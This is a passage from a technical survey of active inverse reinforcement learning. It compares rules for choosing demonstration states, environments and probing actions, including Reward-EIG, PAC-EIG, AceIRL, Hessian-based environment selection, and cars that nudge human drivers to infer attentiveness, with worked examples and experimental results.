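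In a simulated table-setting task, a robot had to learn where someone wanted a vase. Out of 50 random arrangements of the other objects, it asked about the one with the highest 95th-percentile placement error. It learned to place the vase more accurately than a robot that asked about random arrangements, and its actual worst error did not exceed that percentile. In a grid with few informative states, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as active queries to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

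However, the loss from a starting state includes mistakes that the apprentice makes later on. Suppose both actions in state 1 lead to state 2, one with a reward of 2 and the other with −2. In state 2, the actions earn 10 and −10 and end the episode. The learner knows the sizes of these rewards but not which action earns which, so its apprentice chooses between the actions at random with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from state 1 and 10 from state 2, so the rule selects state 1. If episodes are equally likely to start in either state, a demonstration from state 1 lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while one from state 2 would lower it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues, who devised this example, still consider the rule a strong option, and their experiments support that view.

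All of these rules ask what the expert would do in one isolated state. A person may find it easier to drive around in a simulator for a while than to label a pile of unrelated snapshots. Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) therefore proposed a rule for whole trajectories in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*. Their learner averages the expert's policy over its belief to get a predicted policy $\bar\pi$, and picks the starting state $s_0$ with the largest

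$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \bar\pi} \Big[ \sum_{s_t \in \tau} H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 \Big]$$

This is the total entropy of the actions that the learner expects to see along the way. An action can be hard to predict because the learner does not know θ or because the expert is noisy, and entropy counts both:

$$H\big(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) = IG(x) + \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, \theta)\big)$$

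Only the information gain, $IG(x)$, tells the learner anything about the reward. The other term is the randomness that would remain if the learner knew θ. On the nine-cell grid from the first section, with the learner undecided between the two corners, that term is large enough to reverse the ranking for one-step demonstrations:

| Starting cell | Entropy of the predicted step (bits) | Due to the expert's noise | Information gain |
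|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the south row | 1.94 | 1.79 | 0.15 |
| Middle of the north row | 1.85 | 1.55 | 0.30 |

Action entropy favours the south row, where a demonstration is half as informative.

### A jail with nothing left to learn

Bajgar and colleagues built an environment in which this confusion prevents any learning. It is a six-by-six grid with a goal that gives a reward of 100, ordinary cells that give −1 per step, and three kinds of obstacle: mud, water and lava. The learner is given the obstacles' locations but not their rewards, and its prior over the reward for each kind is uniform between −100 and 0. One corner is a jail that an agent can never leave once it enters, whichever of the five actions it takes.

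In the jail all five actions are equally good under every candidate reward, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them uniformly at random. The entropy of each action is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits, the maximum for five actions, and it never falls because the actions carry no information about the reward. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the work, had to cut these demonstrations off at 15 steps, which gives each one about 35 bits of action entropy. No other starting state can score higher, so the action-entropy rule selects the jail every time and the learner gets no information about mud, water or lava. If the designer allows single-state queries in terminal states, the rule has the same problem there, since actions in those states have no effect.

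The binned rule from 2009 avoids this problem. Under every sampled reward, each action in the jail has a probability of one fifth, so all the samples fall in the same bin and the jail's score is zero.

### Learning the reward or learning a good policy

A learner can avoid the trap by scoring starting states with the information gain itself. Bajgar and colleagues call this score Reward-EIG, for expected information gain about the reward:

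$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid \theta, x} \big[ \log p(\tau \mid \theta, x) - \log p(\tau \mid x, b) \big]$$

To estimate the expected information gain, the learner samples rewards from its belief and simulates an expert for each one. It then compares each simulated demonstration's probability under the reward that generated it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under every reward. Simulating the experts requires $Q^*$ values, which Bayesian IRL has already computed.

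Reward-EIG suits a researcher who wants the reward for its own sake, or a designer who wants to use it in a different environment. For the designer, though, it may be better to choose the dynamics instead of the starting state, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does. An apprentice that will work in the environment where it learned does not need some of this information, such as whether the penalty for the lava it already avoids is 60 or 80.

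The alternative score, PAC-EIG, measures information about the apprentice's mistakes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The apprentice policy meets this standard if, under the learner's belief, its regret is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This is stricter than requiring good average performance, and it suits tasks like driving, where a policy that performs very well on average may still have an unacceptable chance of performing terribly.

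Measuring a demonstration's value by the information it provides about total regret can fail. Suppose an apprentice can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two others, worth 50 and −100, and does not know which is which. Each of the others is worth −25 on average, so the apprentice takes the safe action. Its regret is then exactly 50, whichever of the others is the good one. The learner already knows this amount, so a demonstration provides no information about it, even though the demonstration would show the apprentice how to earn 50.

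Bajgar and colleagues solve this by comparing the apprentice's choice $\pi(s)$ with each alternative separately. The immediate regret relative to action $a$ is

$$R_\theta(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*_\theta(s,a) - Q^*_\theta(s,\pi(s))\}$$

In the example, the regret relative to one of the risky actions is 50 and relative to the other is 0, and a demonstration reveals which. To keep the computation manageable, the method reduces each of these numbers to one of three values:

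- "Correct" means that $R_\theta(s,a)$ is zero.
- "Approximately correct" means that it is positive but below $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$.
- "Not correct" means that it is $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ or more.

The threshold includes the factor $1-\gamma$ so that a policy that loses less than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ at every step loses less than $\epsilon$ in total, since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. PAC-EIG is the expected information gain about the whole table of three-valued labels, one for each state-action pair.

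### Why not minimise expected regret directly?

Both scores are substitutes for the regret that the learner expects to have left after a demonstration from a given starting state, which is the obvious score if the aim is a good apprentice. Bajgar and colleagues rejected that score because it takes too much computation, even for a learner that looks only one query ahead. For each starting state and each demonstration the expert might give, the learner has to update its belief, find the best apprentice policy for the new belief, and evaluate that policy under the possible rewards.

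In their timings, drawing a sample of rewards from the belief for a ten-by-ten grid takes about five minutes on one processor thread. One-step demonstrations from 100 cells with five actions give 500 possible new beliefs, so sampling each one afresh would take almost 42 hours to choose a single query. Reweighting the existing sample would save most of that time, but each possible answer would still need its own optimal policy. Longer trajectories add more work, because five steps allow 3,125 sequences of actions from each starting cell. The learner can compute information gain from the sample it already has, without planning for each possible answer.

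Cohn and colleagues computed the one-step improvement in value, but only by restricting the learner to a finite list of possible rewards. The learner could then update its belief exactly, compute each reward's value function in advance, and plan for the average reward after each possible answer. Even with this restriction, Melo and Lopes found the method many times slower than their own on problems with ten states, and left it out of their larger tests.

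### The guarantee

The argument that PAC-EIG eventually produces a reliable apprentice has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC condition, then in at least one state the apprentice's action has a probability of at least $\delta/|S|$ of being "not correct". During learning, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state, so the same action also has a probability of at least $1/|A|$ of being the best one. These two possibilities predict different behaviour. If the apprentice's action is optimal, the expert takes it at least as often as any alternative. If some alternative is better by $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$ or more, the expert takes that alternative at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$ times as often. One more look at the expert in that state therefore has an expected information gain of at least

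$$\frac{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|A|^2\,(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

The labels' initial entropy is at most $\log(3)\,|S|\,|A|\,(|A|-1)$ over all the policies the apprentice might adopt. Dividing this maximum by the minimum gain per query gives an upper bound on the expected number of queries. The three-valued labels matter here because with only two, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", an acceptable action could be almost as bad as an unacceptable one, and the expert's behaviour might barely distinguish them.

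The bound is useless for predicting how many demonstrations are needed. For the eight-by-eight grid in the experiments, with $\beta = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it is about 15 trillion, while the experiments used 150. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and value it mainly because it rules out getting stuck in a place like the jail.

The guarantee also assumes a finite MDP with known dynamics and an expert who follows the Boltzmann formula exactly with a known $\beta$. The probability $1 - \delta$ comes from the learner's belief, so if the prior or the demonstrator model is wrong, the learner can satisfy the condition and still have a bad policy. Bajgar and colleagues describe the result as the first of its kind for a noisy expert. Melo and Lopes's 2013 bound also allows for an expert who makes mistakes, but it requires a finite list of rewards, and in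 its error model, mistakes that lose a lot of reward are no rarer than mistakes that lose little.

### Results on gridworlds

In the jail environment, both information-gain scores led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 random instances. The action-entropy rule made no progress in any of them.

The difference between learning the reward and learning a policy showed up on a ten-by-ten grid with a random reward in every cell, one-step demonstrations and $\beta = 4$. Episodes could start in only two cells, so a good policy would never visit much of the grid. The best method was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the immediate regret in each state by how often the apprentice expects to be there. By the 50th query it had reached zero regret and met the PAC condition with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.1. Reward-EIG, the value-at-risk rule and unweighted PAC-EIG all had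 higher regret. The improvement therefore came from ignoring states the apprentice would not visit, rather than from the three-valued labels alone.

On an eight-by-eight grid where episodes could start anywhere and the expert was noisier ($\beta = 2$), Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG did about equally well at learning the reward and lowering regret. The value-at-risk rule roughly matched them, despite its flaw in the two-state example. The action-entropy rule improved for about 50 queries and then stalled, because it kept choosing states where several actions were similarly good.

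In the workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues also compared trajectories with single states. The learner learned more from one trajectory than from one state. But when it was allowed as many single-state queries as there were steps in a trajectory, on average 8.8, it learned more from the separate queries because it could choose every state itself. In the jail environment, where nearly all the information was in a few cells, even a single well-chosen state was almost as good as a trajectory. Which kind of query is better depends on whether the expert minds answering about nine separate queries more than demonstrating one short trajectory.

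These experiments all used simulated experts that behaved exactly as the learner assumed, in grids of at most 100 cells. They compare the scoring rules fairly but do not test how well the rules work with human experts.

### When the learner has to walk to the question

The methods so far assume that a demonstration can start in any state and that the learner knows the environment's dynamics. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its learner starts each episode in a fixed state, moves through an environment with unknown dynamics, and observes what the expert would do in each state it reaches.

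The expert's advice is hard to interpret if the learner does not know the dynamics. In one illustration, four paths lead to different objects, including a treasure and a carrot. The expert may prefer the treasure but still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very difficult to reach. A learner that does not know about this difficulty would conclude that the expert prefers the carrot. The learner therefore has to explore the paths as well as listen to the advice.

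The AceIRL algorithm uses no prior. It keeps the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy would be optimal, and a margin of error for each state and action that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits. A simple version, AceIRL Greedy, treats these margins as rewards and plans a route through the most uncertain parts of the environment. The full version predicts how much the margins will shrink over the next batch of episodes and picks the exploration policy that should leave the least uncertainty afterwards. It also ignores uncertainty about policies that are clearly not optimal.

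Lindner and colleagues tested both on a version of the four paths with random transition probabilities and a reward at the end of one path. They counted the samples needed to bring regret below 40 percent of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Episodes between updates of the plan | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| 100 | 32,760 | 14,080 |
| 200 | 52,000 | 16,160 |

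Random exploration needed 17,840 samples, fewer than the greedy version. The greedy version keeps visiting whatever was most uncertain at the last update, even if the first few visits have already resolved that uncertainty. The full version accounts for what it will learn during the batch, and long gaps between updates affect it much less. On smaller problems, including random MDPs and a gridworld, all three methods needed similar numbers of samples.

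A learner that could sample any state needed only 1,900 samples on the four paths. The worst-case sample bounds for both kinds of learner are of the same order, $H^5 R_{\max}^2 |S||A|/\epsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. In practice, the two can evidently still need very different numbers of samples. The bounds also assume that the expert never makes a mistake.

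### What one-step planning gives up

None of the scores for choosing starting states includes $n$, the number of demonstrations left, although the best query often depends on it. Suppose the expert wants something from one of 16 cupboards, four in each of four rooms, and never makes a mistake. A demonstration that starts in the hallway shows which room the expert enters and then ends. A demonstration that starts inside a room shows the exact cupboard if it is in that room. Otherwise, it shows only that the expert leaves. Suppose also that the apprentice can open only one cupboard. With one query left, it should request a demonstration from inside a room. With two left, it should request one from the hallway and then one from the room the expert entered, which is certain to reveal the cupboard. A score based on the immediate improvement in the apprentice's policy would wrongly select a room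 for the first of these two queries. Information gain about the reward happens to select the hallway, because that query splits the cupboards more evenly.

Cohn and colleagues saw a similar effect in a 21-by-21 grid with 2,500 candidate rewards. Their rule maximises the immediate gain in value, so it necessarily made the best first query at all four discount factors they tried. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues had the lower loss after four and five queries. With a factor of 0.999, the value rule was ahead again. Cohn and colleagues describe planning over whole sequences of queries as intractable.

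One-step planning can also fail by stopping too early, as the parcel learner in the previous section did when no single further answer could change its delivery. The proof for PAC-EIG rules out this failure because it shows that at least one query has positive information gain as long as the apprentice is not reliable enough. The proof does not show that the learner will reach a reliable policy in close to the fewest possible queries.

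These scores also omit the cost of the expert's time for each query. The designer chooses in advance the loss threshold at which the value-at-risk rule stops and the $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ at which PAC-EIG stops. A learner that solved the full POMDP would accept a less reliable apprentice when the expert's time was expensive.

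## Choosing the environment in which an expert demonstrates

A learner that can only pick starting states always watches the expert in the same environment, so there are some things it cannot learn about the reward. Suppose a person in a simulated building leaves the lobby either by the lift, which goes to the library, or by the stairs, which go to the gym. Let $\theta_1$ be how much the person prefers taking the lift to climbing stairs, and $\theta_2$ how much they prefer the library to the gym. With $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of taking the lift are $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. If the true values are 0.5 and 1.5, the person takes the lift 88 percent of the time. Even after a million trips, the learner knows only that the two numbers add up to 2. The values 2 and 0 fit just as well (someone who prefers the lift and is indifferent between the library and the gym), and so do −1 and 3 (someone who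 prefers the stairs but takes the lift to reach the library).

Moving reward from the library to the lift is an example of potential shaping, the general name for the fees and refunds on the nine-cell grid. The one free number per cell that Cao and colleagues counted there is the value of being in that cell. Take the policy $\pi$ of an expert who gets a small bonus for randomness, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. The reward

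$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, v(s')$$

then makes $\pi$ optimal and gives each state exactly the value $v(s)$. States that the expert cannot reach leave a further gap. If no door opens onto the roof terrace, no trip depends on what the person thinks of it.

If the destinations are swapped, so that the lift goes to the gym and the stairs go to the library, the log-odds of taking the lift become $\theta_1 - \theta_2 = -1$, and the person takes it 27 percent of the time. Combining this difference with the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$ gives $\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_2 = 1.5$. In the POMDP, the learner now requests an environment instead of a starting state, and the recursion over the remaining demonstrations is otherwise the same.

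### How different the environments have to be

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The unknowns are the $2|S|$ values of each state in each environment, and the expert policies in the two environments supply linear equations for them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix that stacks the blocks $(I - \gamma_1 T^1_a,\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a)$ for every action $a$ has rank $2|S| - 1$, where $T^i_a$ holds the transition probabilities for that action in environment $i$. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes failure in terms of reward shaping. The ambiguity remains if different shaping terms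 in the two environments can turn the true reward into the same altered reward.

Some ambiguities about the reward remain however many environments the expert demonstrates in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on an exogenous variable, one the agent's actions do not affect, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days does not change any of the agent's choices, so it cannot be inferred from behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot affect the weather.

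Passing the rank test does not guarantee a precise estimate when demonstrations are limited. Suppose the new layout differs from the original only in that the lift goes to the gym one time in a hundred. The two layouts still identify both numbers in principle, but the log-odds differ by only 0.015. Reducing the standard error of $\theta_2$ to 0.5 would take about 760,000 demonstrations in each layout, compared with about 15 when the destinations are swapped.

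Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-state example in which a learner can infer the opposite of the true reward. Both experts want to be in the same state, but actions have no effect on movement in one expert's environment and almost none in the other's. The opposite reward therefore explains both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on that reward loses about 4.8, where a reward of 1 at every step would total 10. They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle between the two environments' sets of shaping directions. Their bound on the transfer error is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\text{angle}/2)$. In a gridworld where the wind blew north for one expert and east for the other, stronger winds widened the angle,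 and the learned reward transferred better.

### Choosing by regret

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. In each round, it looks for the environment $P$ in which even its best policy has the highest expected regret:

$$\max_{P}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[\, V^*_{\theta,P} - V^{\pi}_{\theta,P} \,\big]$$

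This rule ignores uncertainty that would not affect behaviour in any available environment. It also tends to avoid environments where the task is impossible, because all policies do about equally badly there, so regret is close to zero.

The rule was tested on a maze with lava and three goals. The learner could move the walls and saw two demonstrations per layout. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the others. When the learner chose the layouts, it located all three goals in three rounds. It did not do so with random layouts, some of which had no route to any goal.

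For continuous control tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the belief with best-guess rewards, one from each environment seen so far. After 50 demonstrations, they trained new policies on the learned reward in ten environments where the learner had never seen the expert. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100.

| Task | Learner chooses environments | Random environments | One environment |
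|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |

Choosing the environment helped in the maze and in Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the benefit came from seeing several environments, and random ones were as good as chosen ones, within the margin of error. In Swimmer, a policy that simply copied the expert's actions scored 130, so there was little reason to learn a reward. The method also requires a lot of planning, which grows with the square of the number of rounds, and it has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs.

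### Information as curvature

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues provide a guarantee for learning a reward that works well even in the worst of a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of environments available to the learner. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a) \rangle$, and that the expert maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus over a fixed number of steps, with a known $\beta$.

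Let $V^*_P(\theta)$ be the expert's optimal value in environment $P$, including the bonus. Its gradient is the expected total of each feature that the expert collects, so its Hessian $\mathcal{H}_P(\theta) = \nabla^2 V^*_P(\theta)$ measures how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to a change in $\theta$. If $v^\top \mathcal{H}_P v$ is large, a small change in $\theta$ along the direction $v$ alters the behaviour noticeably, and a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward along $v$. If it is zero, the behaviour does not change, and no number of demonstrations in $P$ will provide that estimate. Potential shaping and unreachable states both produce directions of this second kind.

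When transitions are deterministic, $v^\top \mathcal{H}_P v$ is $\beta$ times the variance of the corresponding feature total across the expert's trajectories. An expert who nearly always does the same thing thus provides little information. For the building, the Hessians are

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{original}} = 0.105 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{H}_{\text{swapped}} = 0.197 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

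The factor in front is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of taking the lift. The original layout is flat along $(1,-1)$, the direction in which liking for the library rises as liking for the lift falls. The swapped layout is curved along that direction and flat along $(1,1)$.

### From the ellipsoid to the next request

The learner estimates $\theta$ by minimising a loss that compares the optimal value under each candidate $\theta$ with the reward the demonstrations would earn under it. At the minimum, the predicted feature totals match the observed ones as closely as possible. The loss for each demonstration ignores the flat directions of its environment, so sampling noise cannot shift the estimate along them.

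After $k$ rounds, the accumulated information is $\mathcal{H}_k = \sum_i \mathcal{H}_{P_i}(\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. Once the learner has enough data, its estimate $\theta_k$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$(\theta_k - \theta^*)^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, (\theta_k - \theta^*) \le \rho_k^2$$

where $\rho_k^2$ grows only logarithmically with $k$. This inequality describes an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions with a lot of information and wide in directions with little. It extends a result for a single environment by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the squared error, weighted by the Hessian, shrinks like $1/n$ with $n$ demonstrations, and that in deterministic environments no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Earlier IRL guarantees had errors that shrank only like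 $1/\sqrt{n}$.

An error in $\theta$ causes a loss in environment $P$ only if behaviour there responds to it. Villin and colleagues therefore score each environment by

$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top \mathcal{H}_P\, v}{v^\top \mathcal{H}_k\, v}$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions about which at least one available environment is informative. They prove that the loss in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)\,\rho_k^2$. The environment with the highest score is therefore the one with the weakest guarantee, and also the one with the most left to teach. The active rule requests the next demonstration there, and computes the Hessians at $\theta_k$ because $\theta^*$ is unknown.

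In the building example, a layout's score is $1/k$ after the learner has seen $k$ demonstrations in it. Suppose the simulator contains ten buildings, nine with the original layout and one with the swapped layout. After 100 demonstrations, a learner that visits the buildings in turn has seen 90 in the original layout and 10 in the swapped one, so its worst score is 1/10. The active rule splits the demonstrations evenly, 50 in each layout, which lowers the worst score to 1/50.

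Villin and colleagues call $g_k(P)$ the information gain, although it is not a reduction in entropy. In their experiments they use a variant, $\log\det(I + \mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2}\mathcal{H}_P\mathcal{H}_k^{-1/2})$, which takes all directions into account. For a Gaussian belief with precision matrix $\mathcal{H}_k$, this variant equals twice the reduction in entropy.

### Why the learner begins by taking turns

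The curvature depends on $\theta$, so a learner with a poor estimate of $\theta$ can misjudge which environments are informative. If it wrongly believed that the person took the lift 99.9 percent of the time, it would expect to learn almost nothing from another trip. The algorithm therefore starts with a round-robin warm-up, in which the learner requests demonstrations from each environment in turn. The warm-up ends when the learner has enough information about $\theta$ in every direction. From then on, the estimated Hessians are within a factor of $e$ of the true ones.

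The theoretical threshold for "enough" warm-up demonstrations grows with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration. For the experiments, which used 100-step demonstrations and $\beta = 20$, the formula gives a warm-up of more than ten million demonstrations, even under the most favourable assumptions about the environments. The learners had 100 demonstrations in total, so Villin and colleagues used a third of them for the warm-up.

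### The guarantee

If the warm-up takes no more than half the budget, the loss in the worst available environment after $n$ demonstrations is at most of order $d_\star d_U / n$, up to logarithmic factors. The factor $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of $\theta$ about which the available environments give information, and $d_\star$ equals $d_U/\beta$ if the environments are deterministic and is larger if they are noisy. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that always takes the environments in turn, the same analysis gives a bound of order $d_\star |\mathcal{P}| / n$. The ten buildings have $d_U = 2$ and $|\mathcal{P}| = 10$, which accounts for the factor of five between the two scores.

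The active rule is greedy, but it doesn't fail the way a greedy rule does on the parity problem, where questions are useful only in combination. After the warm-up, each demonstration adds its own Hessian to the total, regardless of what the learner requests later.

In an environment outside $\mathcal{P}$, the loss has an extra term that never shrinks. It is proportional to that environment's curvature along directions about which no environment in $\mathcal{P}$ provides information. If all ten buildings had the original layout, the learned reward might never predict behaviour in the swapped one. Only adding a different environment to the set can fix this.

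### Results in random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had ten environments and 100 demonstrations. The baselines included behavioural cloning and GAIL, which copy behaviour within one environment, and RIME, which trains a single robust policy on several. When the ten environments were equivalent, all methods performed about equally well. As the environments became more diverse, learners confined to one environment stopped improving. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 environments in which no learner had seen the expert.

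| Method | Training environments evenly diverse | Training environments unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Choosing by regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the environments were evenly diverse, the active rule chose them about equally often and had little advantage over taking turns. The advantage was much larger when some environments were near-duplicates and others were distinct. The theory does not predict this advantage. The reward had 100 parameters, and by Cao and colleagues' count, a single environment typically leaves only about 20 of them free. $d_U$ is therefore about 80 or more, far above the number of environments, which was ten, so the bound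 for taking turns is lower than the bound for the active rule.

The active rule saved the most demonstrations in a set of 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and the same three goals. A learner that used the rule from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that taking turns reached with 100. With the warm-up, the learner caught up only after about 60. The fivefold reduction was therefore achieved without the warm-up, which the guarantee requires. A longer warm-up also always increased the loss in the unevenly diverse random environments. Spending a third of the budget on it raised the loss by about 15 percent, and taking turns throughout roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it naturally starts with environments that give information about uncovered directions. In practice, they add a small constant to $\mathcal{H}_k$,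 which gives those environments very high scores.

About a third of the mazes had no route to any goal, and the active rule often chose them. In an open maze with every goal walled off, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. This inference is less safe with people, because someone shut in a maze might search the walls for a gap, and the learner would mistake that for a preference for cells near walls.

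Villin and colleagues also tried choosing all the environments in advance, with the Hessians computed at $\theta = 0$. This worked nearly as well as the active rule in the random environments. It did worse than taking turns in the mazes, where the learner's ability to react to what it saw evidently mattered.

### What the method takes for granted

Someone has to build the finite set of environments, and the learner must be able to plan in all of them. That is easy for 100 small mazes, but Villin and colleagues expect it to become demanding for large sets. They do not penalize the learner for switching environments. If switching takes a lot of time or effort, the learner can collect a batch of demonstrations each time, and up to a fairly large batch size, the guarantee depends only on the total number of demonstrations.

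The experiments did not test the assumption of known features, because they used a separate feature for every state and action, which can represent any reward. For a larger problem, a designer would have to choose a short list of features. If the list left out something the person cared about, there might be no $\theta$ that explained their behaviour in every environment, and the guarantee would not apply. Villin and colleagues propose using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features, but have not tried it.

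A wrong value of $\beta$ does less damage, since the learner still recovers the true $\theta$ multiplied by a constant. More data does not reduce the resulting loss, but the loss grows only with the square of the relative error in $\beta$, so halving the error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. This holds only if the error is the same in every environment and the expert understands each environment. Suppose the person in the building has not noticed that the destinations have changed and still takes the lift 88 percent of the time. The learner will conclude that $\theta_1$ is 2 and $\theta_2$ is 0, meaning that the person only wants to ride in the lift, when they are actually trying to get to the library.

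## Steering a person into situations that reveal their goal

A learner that picks starting states or rearranges a simulated building loses only time with each query. A car on a highway or a robot in a kitchen has to learn about a person while both are in the middle of a task. It can influence what it observes because people react to what it does. But an action made to learn about the person may slow the task or get in the person's way, and on a road it may cause a crash.

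### A car that tests other drivers

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) studies a self-driving car next to a human driver who is either attentive or distracted. Each kind of driver has its own reward function, so θ has two possible values. Sadigh and colleagues used IRL to learn a general reward function from people driving in a simulator, then adjusted it so that the distracted version gives less weight to avoiding collisions. The lower weight models how distracted drivers behave, although they mind crashing as much as other people do.

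To predict a reaction, the car assumes that the driver knows what it will do over the next few moments and picks the best reply. The car then chooses the actions with the highest expected total, over that short horizon, of

$$r = H(b) - H(b') + \lambda\, r_{\text{task}}$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are its beliefs before and after the driver reacts. The first two terms are the fall in entropy, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much task reward the car gives up for it. Suppose that edging towards the next lane has an expected information gain of 0.5 bits and loses 2 units of task reward. The car edges over if $\lambda$ is below 0.25 and stays put if it is above. Sadigh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by experiment. They kept the task reward in the objective partly for safety, since entropy alone puts no penalty on a collision.

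With this objective, the car found manoeuvres that engineers would normally have to write by hand. It nudged into the other driver's lane, braked lightly in front of them, or inched forward at an intersection. An attentive driver usually slowed down or kept a larger distance, while a distracted one carried on. A second car used only the task reward and updated its belief from what it happened to see. It stayed in its lane or waited at the intersection, and both kinds of driver behave much the same in those situations.

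Eight people then drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car's belief was more accurate than the passive car's whether the driver was attentive or distracted. The probing car also drove more cautiously when the driver was distracted, moving back to its own lane or backing out of the intersection. Sadigh and colleagues measured the accuracy of the belief and do not claim that their method earns more reward in the underlying POMDP. They also did not ask people how they felt about being probed.

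The method needs a lot of computation because each candidate plan for the car requires another optimisation to predict how the driver will respond. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced this inner optimisation with a neural network that predicts how people with different personalities walk through a crowd. Their robot can probe tens of people at once. In simulation, its estimates of their personalities had 29.2 percent less error and 79.9 percent less uncertainty than estimates from passive observation, so the robot's confidence may have grown faster than its accuracy. Ji and colleagues had to make the robot less aggressive to keep people comfortable.

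Probing works only as long as people react as the learner expects. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a car that used the same kind of driver model to slow people down rather than to learn about them. Each participant met the car 36 times. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others watched animations online and chose whether to yield or pass. People often gave way at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often and the drivers got further along the road. A car that used this model for probing could mistake an attentive driver who had learned to ignore its nudges for a distracted one. Sagheb and colleagues therefore treat the person's strategy as a hidden state that changes in response to the robot. A later section covers influence that changes what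 the person wants.

### Committing to a policy and watching the response

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses no information bonus. In one of its tasks, a person steers a cart through a grid of locked cells to collect prizes, and the learner unlocks doors without knowing where the prizes are. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy $\pi_1$. The person sees it and responds with a policy $\pi_2$, and both follow their policies until the episode ends.

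Once the learner has committed, the person faces an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities average over the learner's actions:

$$T_{\pi_1}(s' \mid s, a_H) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_1(a_R \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$$

Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing an environment for the person, except that the rewards in that environment now count towards the learner's score.

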